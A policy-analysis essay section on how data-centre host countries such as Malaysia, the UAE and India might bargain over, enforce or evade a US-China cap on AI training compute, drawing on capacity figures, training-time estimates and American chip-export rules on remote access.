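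If the United States and China enforced a cap together, they could punish open refusal severely. Enforcing the cap slowly and unevenly would be safer for the host, because deliberate delay is hard to tell from incompetence. A host might therefore promise to do better once it had more money and training and a guaranteed supply of chips, rather than make threats. The two powers might suspect it was exaggerating its difficulties, but proving this would take inspections, which the host could also delay.

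A host has less bargaining power if other countries can replace it. Harithas expected Australia to capture much of the demand that American limits on chip exports would displace from Malaysia. If several countries want the same data centre, each has a reason to accept stricter terms than its rivals. Competition would also lower the price of hidden capacity, because a power that wanted to cheat could choose the cheapest host willing to take the risk.

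A host is harder to replace as an enforcer than as a site for new data centres. Australian inspectors cannot search a building in Johor, so if Malaysia fails to police the chips already there, no other host can make up for it. A cap needs every important host to cooperate, because a power could cheat through any one that ignored violations. Malaysia would therefore have more influence over whether existing data centres were policed than over where companies built the next ones. The powers could respond by sending new chips to more cooperative countries, and Malaysia's influence would then decline as its chips aged.

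### Whether hosts could form a bloc

Hosts could reduce this competition by bargaining together. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, let a group of close allies buy advanced chips freely, barred China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and set limits for nearly everyone else, including all five hosts. In response, Harithas argued that some of the countries with limits might form their own bloc, seeking a "Third Way", rather than work their way up to the privileged group or drift towards China.

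Members of the bloc Harithas imagined would pool computing power across borders, design modest chips for particular industrial uses, and build on openly published AI models, many of them Chinese. They would not try to match American technology. He expected countries to drift slowly away from American control rather than rebel. He thought that control would last only while obeying the rules was less burdensome than switching, the alternatives remained inefficient, and China's own AI technology developed more slowly than Washington expected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so his prediction was never tested.

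Since then, hosts have mostly joined a group led by a great power. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, grew from seven countries in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). Singapore was a founding signatory, then the only one in Southeast Asia (Ang, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, 2025). The UAE joined in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Major move*, which also reported that Saudi Arabia was outside the group but had negotiated its own AI deal with Washington. India joined on 20 February (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). In July, China announced a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with 29 founding members, according to The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*.

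A host that joins Pax Silica can still work with other hosts. Members of a bloc would gain by holding out together, but each could gain more by making a separate deal first. Campbell describes an "every-country-for-itself" approach among Southeast Asian governments in the 2025 tariff negotiations, when the United States discouraged them from negotiating jointly. She also cites research by the political scientist Wen Zha, who found that hedging can work for individual members of the regional association, ASEAN, while weakening the association itself. A bloc would also be limited by money. The think tank Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could approach the spending of the superpowers, when five American companies alone expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Harithas's bloc would not need to match that, but it would need enough computing power to make independence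 worth having.

A joint cap would give hosts a stronger common grievance, because the two powers would be making rules for them without their consent. In the more hopeful of Campbell's two futures with a G2 concert, Southeast Asian states respond by negotiating as a group. But a joint cap that China meant to enforce would also cut off new chips from the bloc's most likely outside supplier. Without such a cap, countries that resented American rules could turn to Chinese models and eventually Chinese chips. The hosts' best tactic might be to refuse to sign until the powers met shared demands, such as votes on future limits. The powers would find it hard to replace five hosts at once, but they could offer generous terms to whichever signed first.

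### What the models leave out

The decision rule treats a country as one person with one set of accounts. Kuik's theory in *Explaining Hedging* is more realistic about domestic politics. It holds that governments want security, prosperity and independence, but no single policy provides all three. When there is no immediate threat, their choice depends largely on how the ruling politicians justify their power at home. A government that relies on economic growth for support will tend to play down distant risks, so it might take the $2 billion and leave a successor to worry about the $40 billion. One that relies on national pride might turn foreign inspectors away even if it had nothing to hide and the refusal cost it money.

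Companies also make their own decisions. Harithas points out that cloud providers follow economic logic rather than national security priorities, and go where power is cheap and incentives are generous. Suppose an operator earns $100 million a year from an unreported tenant, and would lose a business worth $400 million if anyone found out. The operator would expect to profit from cheating whenever p, the chance of detection, is below 25 per cent. The country might lose $40 billion, but the company would bear almost none of that loss. The government could narrow the gap between its losses and the operator's with prison sentences and very large fines, provided it could find the operator.

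A host with a weak administration might not find an illegal cluster on its territory. Suppose that, without inspections, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a foreign power will discover such a cluster and punish the host with a loss of $40 billion. If inspections halve that chance, they save the host an average of $400 million a year, and it should be willing to spend up to that amount on them. But if its inspectors are too few or too poorly trained to change the odds much, it has little reason to send them out, and a harsher penalty would not help much. The United States and China would get more enforcement by paying to train the inspectors than by raising the penalty.

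## Figures on computing capacity, investment and trade

Public figures give some idea of what each host could gain from hidden capacity and would lose if a great power punished it. Malaysia publishes the most figures. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reported that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, a figure from its trade minister. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved.

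In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed the Gulf companies G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to a memo by Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The wording does not make clear whether each company may buy 35,000 or the two must share them.

The table compares these figures with the nearest equivalents for the other hosts. The trade figures cover only goods, are in rounded US dollars, and come from American and Chinese customs data. The arms shares are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

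| | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE | Saudi Arabia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power in operation | about 1.5 GW average use (estimate, 2026) | 1.4 GW (2024) | a few hundred MW (2025) | a few hundred MW (2025) | about 1.5 GW (2025) |
| Planned power | 23.5 GW maximum demand, including existing sites (Nov 2026) | at least 0.3 GW more (2024) | 5 GW campus (May 2025) | 1.9 GW at Humain by 2030 (2025) | Google campus of about 1 GW (Oct 2025) |
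| Known AI chips | no official count | no official count | equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft; up to 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 and Humain (Nov 2025) | the same GB300 approval (Nov 2025) | about 38,000 in a government scheme (2025) |
| Investment approved or pledged | $30bn approved (Jan–Sep 2026) | $9bn from Amazon, 2024–28 (May 2024) | $15bn from Microsoft, 2023–29 (Nov 2025) | over $5bn from Amazon and Humain (May 2025) | $67.5bn from Google, Microsoft and Amazon (late 2025) |
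| Goods trade with the United States | $80bn (2024) | $90bn (2024) | $35bn (2024) | $25bn (2024) | $130bn (2024) |
| Goods trade with China | $210bn (2024) | $110bn (2024) | $100bn (2024) | $110bn (2024) | $140bn (2024) |
| Defence ties | no alliance; consults Britain and others (since 1971) | American forces may use its bases until 2035 (2019 agreement) | American forces at Al Dhafra air base; "major defense partner" (2024) | 74% of arms imports from the United States (2020–24); defence agreement (Nov 2025) | 36% of arms imports from Russia, its largest supplier (2020–24); no alliance |

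These numbers are only roughly comparable. Malaysia's investment figure is a government total, while the others are pledges by particular companies. Amazon's share of the Indian total covers all its businesses there. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's speed, so Microsoft's stock in the UAE was equivalent to about 7,000 H100s. The trade figures predate the tariffs and trade deals of 2025 and 2026.

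### Announced and built capacity

Malaysia's energy ministry expects national electricity demand of 22.5 GW in 2027, with data centres taking 11 per cent of it, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). That share is about 2.5 GW. Malaysia's data centres cannot be using 23.5 GW, because that is more than the whole country uses.

Current use is lower still. Data centres took an average of 7 per cent of Malaysia's power in 2026 up to September, and a record 9.3 per cent in one hot week of August, according to the head of the Energy Commission, quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). If national demand is a little below the 2027 forecast, those shares come to roughly 1.5 GW on average and 2 GW at the peak. The minister's figure is about fifteen times the average, probably because it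 counts everything operators could draw if they finished every site and ran it at full load.

According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), the research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2031. That would be 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, up from 6 per cent in 2026. The 2031 forecast is equivalent to an average load of 3.4 GW. BMI's percentages imply about 1 GW for Johor in 2026, which is consistent with the national estimate of 1.5 GW.

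Malaysia is unlikely to build most of the 23.5 GW soon. BMI thinks grid connections could be a worse bottleneck than power stations. The national utility plans to spend RM43 billion on the grid, but large grid projects usually take five to ten years. The energy ministry expects data centres to use only about 10.5 GW even in 2050, which is 21 per cent of its forecast for national demand (49.8 GW). An Energy Commission official gave a much steeper forecast of up to 31 per cent of peninsular demand by 2035. Zulkifli (2026), in *Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak*, reports that capacity is expected to almost quadruple, which would bring it from 1.5 or 2 GW to between 6 and 8 GW.

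Operators have a reason to reserve more power than they need. An anonymous, Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators sign large electricity deals early to lock in the price, and that the profit from future demand could exceed the penalty for not using the power. He said operators might have set aside half of this capacity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules. He is only one source, but his account would explain why the reservations exceed national demand for electricity.

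The Gulf has a similar gap. Soliman estimates that one gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the UAE's 5 GW campus would need 2.5 million chips, while 35,000 chips would fill only 70 MW. The first stage of the campus, planned for 2026, was 200 MW.

A host country's influence over a cap would come mainly from the chips already on its territory, so a country whose capacity is mostly still planned would have less influence than its announcements suggest. It would also have more reason to fear a cap, which could stop the growth it was counting on.

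### What a host's chips could train

Rearranging the earlier calculation for ten thousand H100s gives the time that a training run takes:

time = C ÷ (N × r × u),

where C is the run's total FLOP, N the number of chips, r each chip's top speed in operations a second, and u the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, again 40 per cent. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, r is about 10¹⁵ for an H100 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for a GB300.

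A site rated at 12 million TPP, a threshold in American chip rules, could complete the largest training run allowed by MIRI's draft agreement, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 39 days. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations a second, the speed of about 760 H100s. The 39-day figure assumes that the site runs at 40 per cent of that speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

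The 35,000 chips approved for the Gulf are far more powerful. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would together perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days. If the approval allows each of the two companies to buy 35,000 chips, pooling them would halve the time.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s (12 million TPP) | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
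| 2,000 H100s | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 35,000 GB300s (about 70 MW) | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |
| 500,000 GB300s (about 1 GW) | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days |

These times could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve them, while a badly run cluster might reach only 20 per cent of its top speed, which would double them. The last row is rather theoretical, since few developers could keep half a million chips working efficiently on a single run.

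A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a very capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A site drawing 70 MW, about a twentieth of what Malaysia's data centres use now, therefore has enough computing power to train most of these models in about a month. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

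This worried some people who had hoped to limit AI through chips. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying computing power. The post added that Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning done after the first stage of training, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most models, so the strongest could have used more. He considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. The 35,000 chips would need about 100 days for that.

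To copy Anthropic's work, a developer would need the algorithms, the data, and enough chips for many experiments as well as the final training run. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that already knew the methods, however, could run its experiments at home and rent computing power in Johor or Abu Dhabi only for the final run.

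The figure also affects where a cap should set its limits. Belfield's proposal, with the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models without notifying anyone. A stricter limit would cover those models but would require hosts to police smaller sites. A site with about 4,000 GB300s has the computing power of 10,000 H100s, and is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find. It could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the site would need only a month. A host willing to hide chips could therefore matter to the United States or China even if its industry were small by American standards.

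### Who uses the capacity

If all the power that Malaysia's data centres use went to chips like the GB300, the country would have about 750,000 of them by Soliman's ratio. The true number must be much lower. Industry sources told Mustaffa that some Malaysian data centres run applications such as social media and e-commerce, which need far fewer AI chips. A building's electricity bill does not show whether a tenant is training a model, running one or storing photographs.

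Investment figures are not much better for identifying who uses the data centres. American investors had about RM60 billion of projects approved in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese and Singaporean investors about RM38 billion each. These sums must include other industries, because together they exceed the total for data centres. Even a breakdown for data centres alone would show only the investors' nationality, and an American-owned data centre can have a Chinese tenant.

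The investor's recorded nationality may be misleading. Singapore and Hong Kong were the main sources of foreign direct investment in Malaysia in 2025, according to the national statistics department's *Statistik Pelaburan Langsung Asing di Malaysia (FDI)* (DOSM, 2026). Companies from all over the world invest through those two cities, so some of this money may have come from California or Shenzhen.

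The most direct evidence of Chinese demand in these figures is a claim by Mustaffa's anonymous source that operators reserved half of their future capacity for Chinese clients, and nobody is using that power yet. Under a cap, the United States and China would therefore start out knowing roughly how much electricity each host's data centres used, but little about whose models they were training.

### Approved investment and the income a host keeps

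Malaysia approved RM152.9 billion of investment in information and communications in 2025, mostly for data centres, cloud computing and AI, according to *Malaysia records historic RM426.7 billion in approved investments for 2025* by MIDA, the government's investment agency. Approved investment is often spent over several years, and some projects never go ahead. The sector's net inflow of foreign direct investment that year was only about RM32 billion, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (DOSM).

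That comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because approvals include investment by Malaysians and DOSM subtracts money that foreign companies take out. But the RM152.9 billion still greatly overstates how much Malaysia had already gained.

Data-centre approvals also seem to have slowed before Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026. They totalled RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 44 per cent of all approvals, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026). Subtracting this from the nine-month total leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, or 21 per cent of that quarter's approvals. One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a few very large projects can move the total.

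Much of the investment that arrives is soon spent on imported chips and equipment. TechNode Global reported that MIDA expected data centres to contribute RM14.1 billion to Malaysia's economy in 2025. DOSM's figures imply a gross domestic product (GDP) of about RM2,030 billion that year, so the expected contribution was about 0.7 per cent of GDP. It was also less than a tenth of the investment approved for information and communications that year.

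Construction is the most visible benefit. Malaysia's non-residential building grew by 16.7 per cent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, and the statistics department said data centres drove the growth, according to AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026). Spending on machinery and equipment rose by 12.7 per cent. Builders' wages stay largely in the country, but the work ends when the site opens unless another project follows. If a government depended on a steady supply of new projects, a cap would affect it within a year or two, even if every existing data centre stayed open.

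Data centres create few permanent jobs relative to the investment they attract. Services attracted 69 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, and data centres and cloud computing made up nearly two-thirds of that. The government expected services to provide only 35 per cent of the new jobs (34,475 out of 99,030). This amounts to RM4.3 million of investment per service job, compared with about RM1.1 million per job in the rest of the economy. Investment per job is probably higher for data centres alone.

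Electricity sales bring in a steadier income. A load of 1.5 GW uses about 13 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would bring in RM6.5 billion at an assumed price of half a ringgit each. Much of that pays for gas and coal. The host also has to expand its grid and power stations. Malaysia's economy minister says the country will need another nine gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2032, partly because it is phasing out coal. Landowners gain only once, when they sell a site. Tax could bring in more in the long run, though governments often waive some of it to attract the investment.

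G42 and Humain own or will own much of their capacity, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia would keep more of the profits and bear more of the losses if the chips sat idle. Singapore has little room for new sites but earns money from the banks, lawyers and head offices that serve data centres elsewhere in the region. A cap that slowed building in Johor would therefore reduce Singapore's income too.

A great power could probably put more pressure on Malaysia by restricting its exports than by withholding chips. Losing the whole data-centre industry would cost Malaysia the equivalent of about $3.5 billion a year at the 2025 level, plus the growth it had hoped for. Malaysia sold about $50 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Heavy tariffs or a ban on those goods could quickly do more damage than an end to chip deliveries, and would hit factories that employ far more people than data centres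 do.

American companies would share some of that damage. Foreign companies earned RM98.2 billion from their investments in Malaysia in 2025, of which RM45.6 billion went to investors from the Americas, chiefly the United States. Washington would have to consider American companies' objections before punishing Malaysia, which gives Malaysia a little protection unrelated to AI.

### Exposure to an American cut-off

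An American cut-off could end a country's chip supplies, its access to the American market or American military help. The UAE looks the most exposed across the three combined, followed by Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia and India. This ranking is a judgement, because military help and lost trade can't be measured in a common unit.

The UAE comes first because it depends on the United States for its security and its AI plans. No other country could easily supply 2.5 million advanced chips for its campus. Saudi Arabia relies even more on American weapons, but has built less of its economic strategy around AI so far. *Imports and Influence* (Leber 2025) finds little prospect of China replacing the United States as the Gulf's protector. Most Chinese foreign-policy experts oppose military commitments in the Middle East, and China has mostly sold the Gulf states arms that the United States refused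 to provide. The UAE has bought more arms from European countries, which would slightly reduce the effect of an American arms embargo.

Singapore has American aircraft, close military cooperation with the United States, and American trade worth about 16 per cent of its GDP. Malaysia's trade with the United States is worth about 19 per cent of its GDP, but it has no comparable security tie to lose. Overall, the two countries have similar amounts to lose, but Malaysia would have much more to lose than Singapore if only chips were counted. Under the new American rule, exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). Malaysia has many more data centres that still need those chips.

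India is the least exposed. Its trade with the United States was about 3 per cent of its GDP in 2024, it buys most of its weapons elsewhere, and its companies have a huge domestic market. Losing American chips would still badly set back its AI industry.

### Exposure to Chinese retaliation

The order is almost reversed for China. Malaysia is the most exposed, followed by Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India. Malaysia's trade with China in 2024 was worth about half its GDP by Chinese customs figures, but about a quarter by Malaysia's own, partly because the two governments count goods that pass through other ports differently. Even the lower figure is a larger share of GDP than any other host's trade with China. Chinese firms are also among the largest investors in Malaysia.

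Trade with China was equal to about a fifth of GDP for both Singapore and the UAE, and about a tenth for Saudi Arabia. China would find it hard to punish the Gulf states by refusing their oil, since it needs the oil and they could sell it to others. Withholding equipment might work better. Leber reports that the Gulf monarchies' imports from China have nearly tripled since 2008, while those from the United States stopped growing around 2012. From 2018 to 2023, almost 80 per cent of the mobile-phone base stations the monarchies imported were Chinese. China could cause trouble within months by refusing to supply spare parts.

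Of the five countries, India has the least trade with China relative to GDP, at less than 4 per cent, though Indian factories rely on Chinese components that they could not replace quickly. Trade figures do not measure military risk, which would be highest for India because it is the only one that borders China, and Chinese troops there could put pressure on it.

A host that refused a joint cap enforced by both powers would face both kinds of punishment at once. Trade with the United States and China equals at least 40 per cent of GDP for Malaysia, more than a third for Singapore and about 7 per cent for India. Judged by trade alone, Malaysia and Singapore would find it hardest to refuse a cap and India would find it easiest, with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in between. For the two Gulf states, however, an American threat to withdraw military protection could outweigh the difference in trade.

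Leaders might not judge these losses by their monetary value alone. The UAE relies heavily on American protection, yet it gave up its attempt to buy American F-35 fighters rather than satisfy Washington's concerns about its ties with China, according to Leber. A government may value its freedom to deal with both powers more than advanced aircraft, and it might make the same choice about chips.

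## United States chip rules as a partial test of a cap

Since 2022, host governments have faced American limits on AI chips. Their response to those limits is the closest available evidence of how they would treat a compute cap, which they have never faced. The comparison is imperfect because Washington set the limits alone, aimed them at China and has changed them nearly every year.

### From chip sales to country limits

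The controls began in October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. According to BIS's revision a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the controls were meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance.

Companies soon found ways around the first thresholds. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that BIS relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, a speed that manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. Developers could also train models on large numbers of slower chips, though inefficiently. A cap that counted only the fastest chips would have the same weakness. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting in H100-equivalents.

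The 2023 revision changed the thresholds and also affected host countries. From 17 November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor could no longer freely buy H100s, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

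The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, came closer to a cap than any other American measure because it set a numerical limit for each capped country. From 2025 through 2027, each could accumulate chips totalling up to 790 million TPP, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests could get up to twice that limit.

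The basic limit came to 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. That many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, so the limit would have restrained a host's industry without preventing a very large training run. Data-centre companies from the United States and certain allies could also apply to build beyond the limit, under a single authorisation that let them build almost anywhere, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

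The offer to double a country's limit would have shown what hosts were willing to promise in return for chips. But in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The American chip industry's trade association had objected to a "country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products regardless of use (SIA, 2025). American partners and allies had also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

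The United States has since both loosened and tightened its controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. The conditions included identity checks on customers and a list of remote users from China and seven other places (Federal Register, 2026).

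In May 2026, BIS turned to the overseas units of Chinese companies. By November, BIS was saying that existing law required a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The requirement still did not cover companies that only rented the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS issued it without first asking for comments, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

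A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule's text covers data centres in any country, although Johnson describes them as being in embargoed countries. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary, because the location of the ultimate parent also counts.

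The threshold equals about 760 H100s, so the Shanghai company renting two thousand in Johor would be well over it. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator renting a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Singapore would therefore need a licence only if the two sites worked as one system.

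Operators also have duties after they have installed the chips. An operator that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rented them to a Chinese developer would need a licence for the change if the total passed the threshold, even if the chips came inside a foreign-made server. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions. BIS will judge applications case by case.

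The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS believes the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries, and American officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier meets reporting conditions, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore keep receiving chips for its own data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian operator would have to wait for its supplier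 to get one.

Most of these duties fall on companies, but BIS also warns governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. It could also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Import restrictions would probably hurt Malaysia most.

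### What applies in the Gulf and India

Older rules already cover the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so they are not among the newly named countries. The November rule restores licence requirements for three of BIS's country groups. BIS has long placed both Gulf states in one of these, Group D:4, which concerns missile technology, but India is in none of the three.

| | Malaysia and Singapore | UAE and Saudi Arabia | India |
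|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to import advanced chips | Yes, new | Yes, restored | No general requirement |
| Exclusion for American-owned users | Yes, with reports | No | Not needed |
| Licence to give Chinese-headquartered customers more than 12 million TPP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An American cloud company would therefore need a licence to bring chips into Abu Dhabi but not into Johor. An Indian operator could import chips more easily than a Malaysian one, as long as it did not rent too many to Chinese customers. If India began to attract those customers anyway, the Commerce Secretary could add India to the list.

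### Arguments over controlling remote access

Supporters of these controls argue that it makes little sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article published six months before the rule, describes two large rentals, both of them legal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

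Some opponents answer that individual rentals are too small to matter. They argue that INF Tech's chips could fine-tune an advanced model (adapt it with some further training) but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The arithmetic only partly supports this. If the chips were about as fast as GB300s and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, in about two weeks they could perform the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3. They would need well over a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach it in less than three months.

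A better argument against the controls is that the United States can monitor rented chips more easily. American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan considers the value of this information an open question. If Chinese companies move their training to Chinese chips at home, the United States might see less of their work and so know less when negotiating a cap or checking compliance with it.

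Tan also reports that the controls could strengthen the United States' bargaining position, since it could offer to relax them in return for concessions. Opponents reply that the United States can impose the controls only once, so using them early would give up the threat of imposing them later and push China to become independent of American chips sooner.

Host countries would bear part of the cost. Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of South-East Asia's computing power under contracts of five to seven years. An operator that fails to get a licence by February may have to break a contract that was legal when it signed. The host government might reasonably object that Washington was regulating data centres abroad without compensating for the lost business.

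The rule also lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, because a sale to an American data centre is not an export. A company that lost its chips in Johor might look for replacements in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap by extending its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised one on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators have backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not approved the bill when Tan wrote in May. Until such a bill passes, a host can complain that Washington bars it from business that is still legal for American companies.

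### How Beijing might respond

China's most useful precedent is from 2025, when the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry responded to this and to American tariffs by imposing sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Tan notes that China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American defence companies depend. The two governments then suspended their measures under a one-year truce.

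If Beijing responded to the November rule in the same way, it would press Washington directly and have less need to punish a host that complied. But a compromise between the two powers could still hurt that host. If Malaysia forced out its operators' Chinese tenants in January and the United States relaxed the rule in March in exchange for rare earths, Malaysia would have lost the customers for nothing. After the AI Diffusion Rule and the suspended controls on subsidiaries, a cautious government has good reason to wait before enforcing an expensive rule.

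Beijing's interests are also mixed. It has pressed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, and it showed little enthusiasm when Washington offered to sell them Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. It might therefore object less to losing some rented American chips than the companies renting them would. But Tan argues that renting is one reason Beijing feels it can forgo buying American chips, so losing both options could provoke a stronger response. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese readout's one sentence on AI was about safety. This is weak evidence of how China will eventually respond, because existing rentals could continue until February.

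### Doubts about enforcement

BIS may not have enough staff to police the rule. According to Tan, reports by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, show that BIS already struggles to check hardware exports. BIS also has to enforce a rule it did not write, which its press release attributes to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

Much of the work will fall to data-centre operators, who must find out who owns their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company registered elsewhere, hide its engineers' location with a virtual private network, or divide its work among unrelated operators so that each share stayed below 12 million TPP. Dividing a single training run would slow it down badly, but a developer could still spread out smaller experiments. Under American export law, a supplier's "knowledge" includes awareness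 that something is highly probable, so an operator cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs, although a well-made shell company may leave none.

The exemption for recommender systems creates a harder problem, because the same chips can recommend videos and train language models. A social-media company might rent 5,000 chips for its video feed and train a model on half of them at night. The operator could probably detect this by monitoring what the chips run, but cloud companies generally say they do not do so, partly to protect customers' privacy.

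Past rentals may also lead to a legal fight. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, and advises companies to consider raising concerns during the comment period. An operator with a doubtful customer would have a reason to consult lawyers before opening its records.

Malaysia's police and regulators could solve some of these problems, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must usually rely on an operator to cooperate or threaten to restrict the operator's future supply of chips. The United States therefore needs Malaysia's help, and under a cap both the United States and China would need it.

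### What the rule can show about a joint cap

Evidence that a host helped enforce the November rule would be more informative about its behaviour under a joint cap than evidence that it did not. A government that shared customer records with BIS despite Chinese opposition would probably share them with both powers under a joint cap, because doing so would no longer mean taking a side. A government that refused might have been protecting its ties with Beijing, and it could lose that reason to refuse if Beijing wanted the cap to work. This inference fails if China signed a cap but secretly wanted extra chips, because a host could then please Beijing by hiding them.

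BIS requires suppliers and operators to get licences, but host governments have no duty to find clusters, keep a register or admit inspectors. Malaysia's companies might comply for fear of losing Nvidia chips even if their government never checked. Their compliance would be good evidence about the companies, but it would not show whether the Malaysian government could find the small clusters that MIRI's draft covers.

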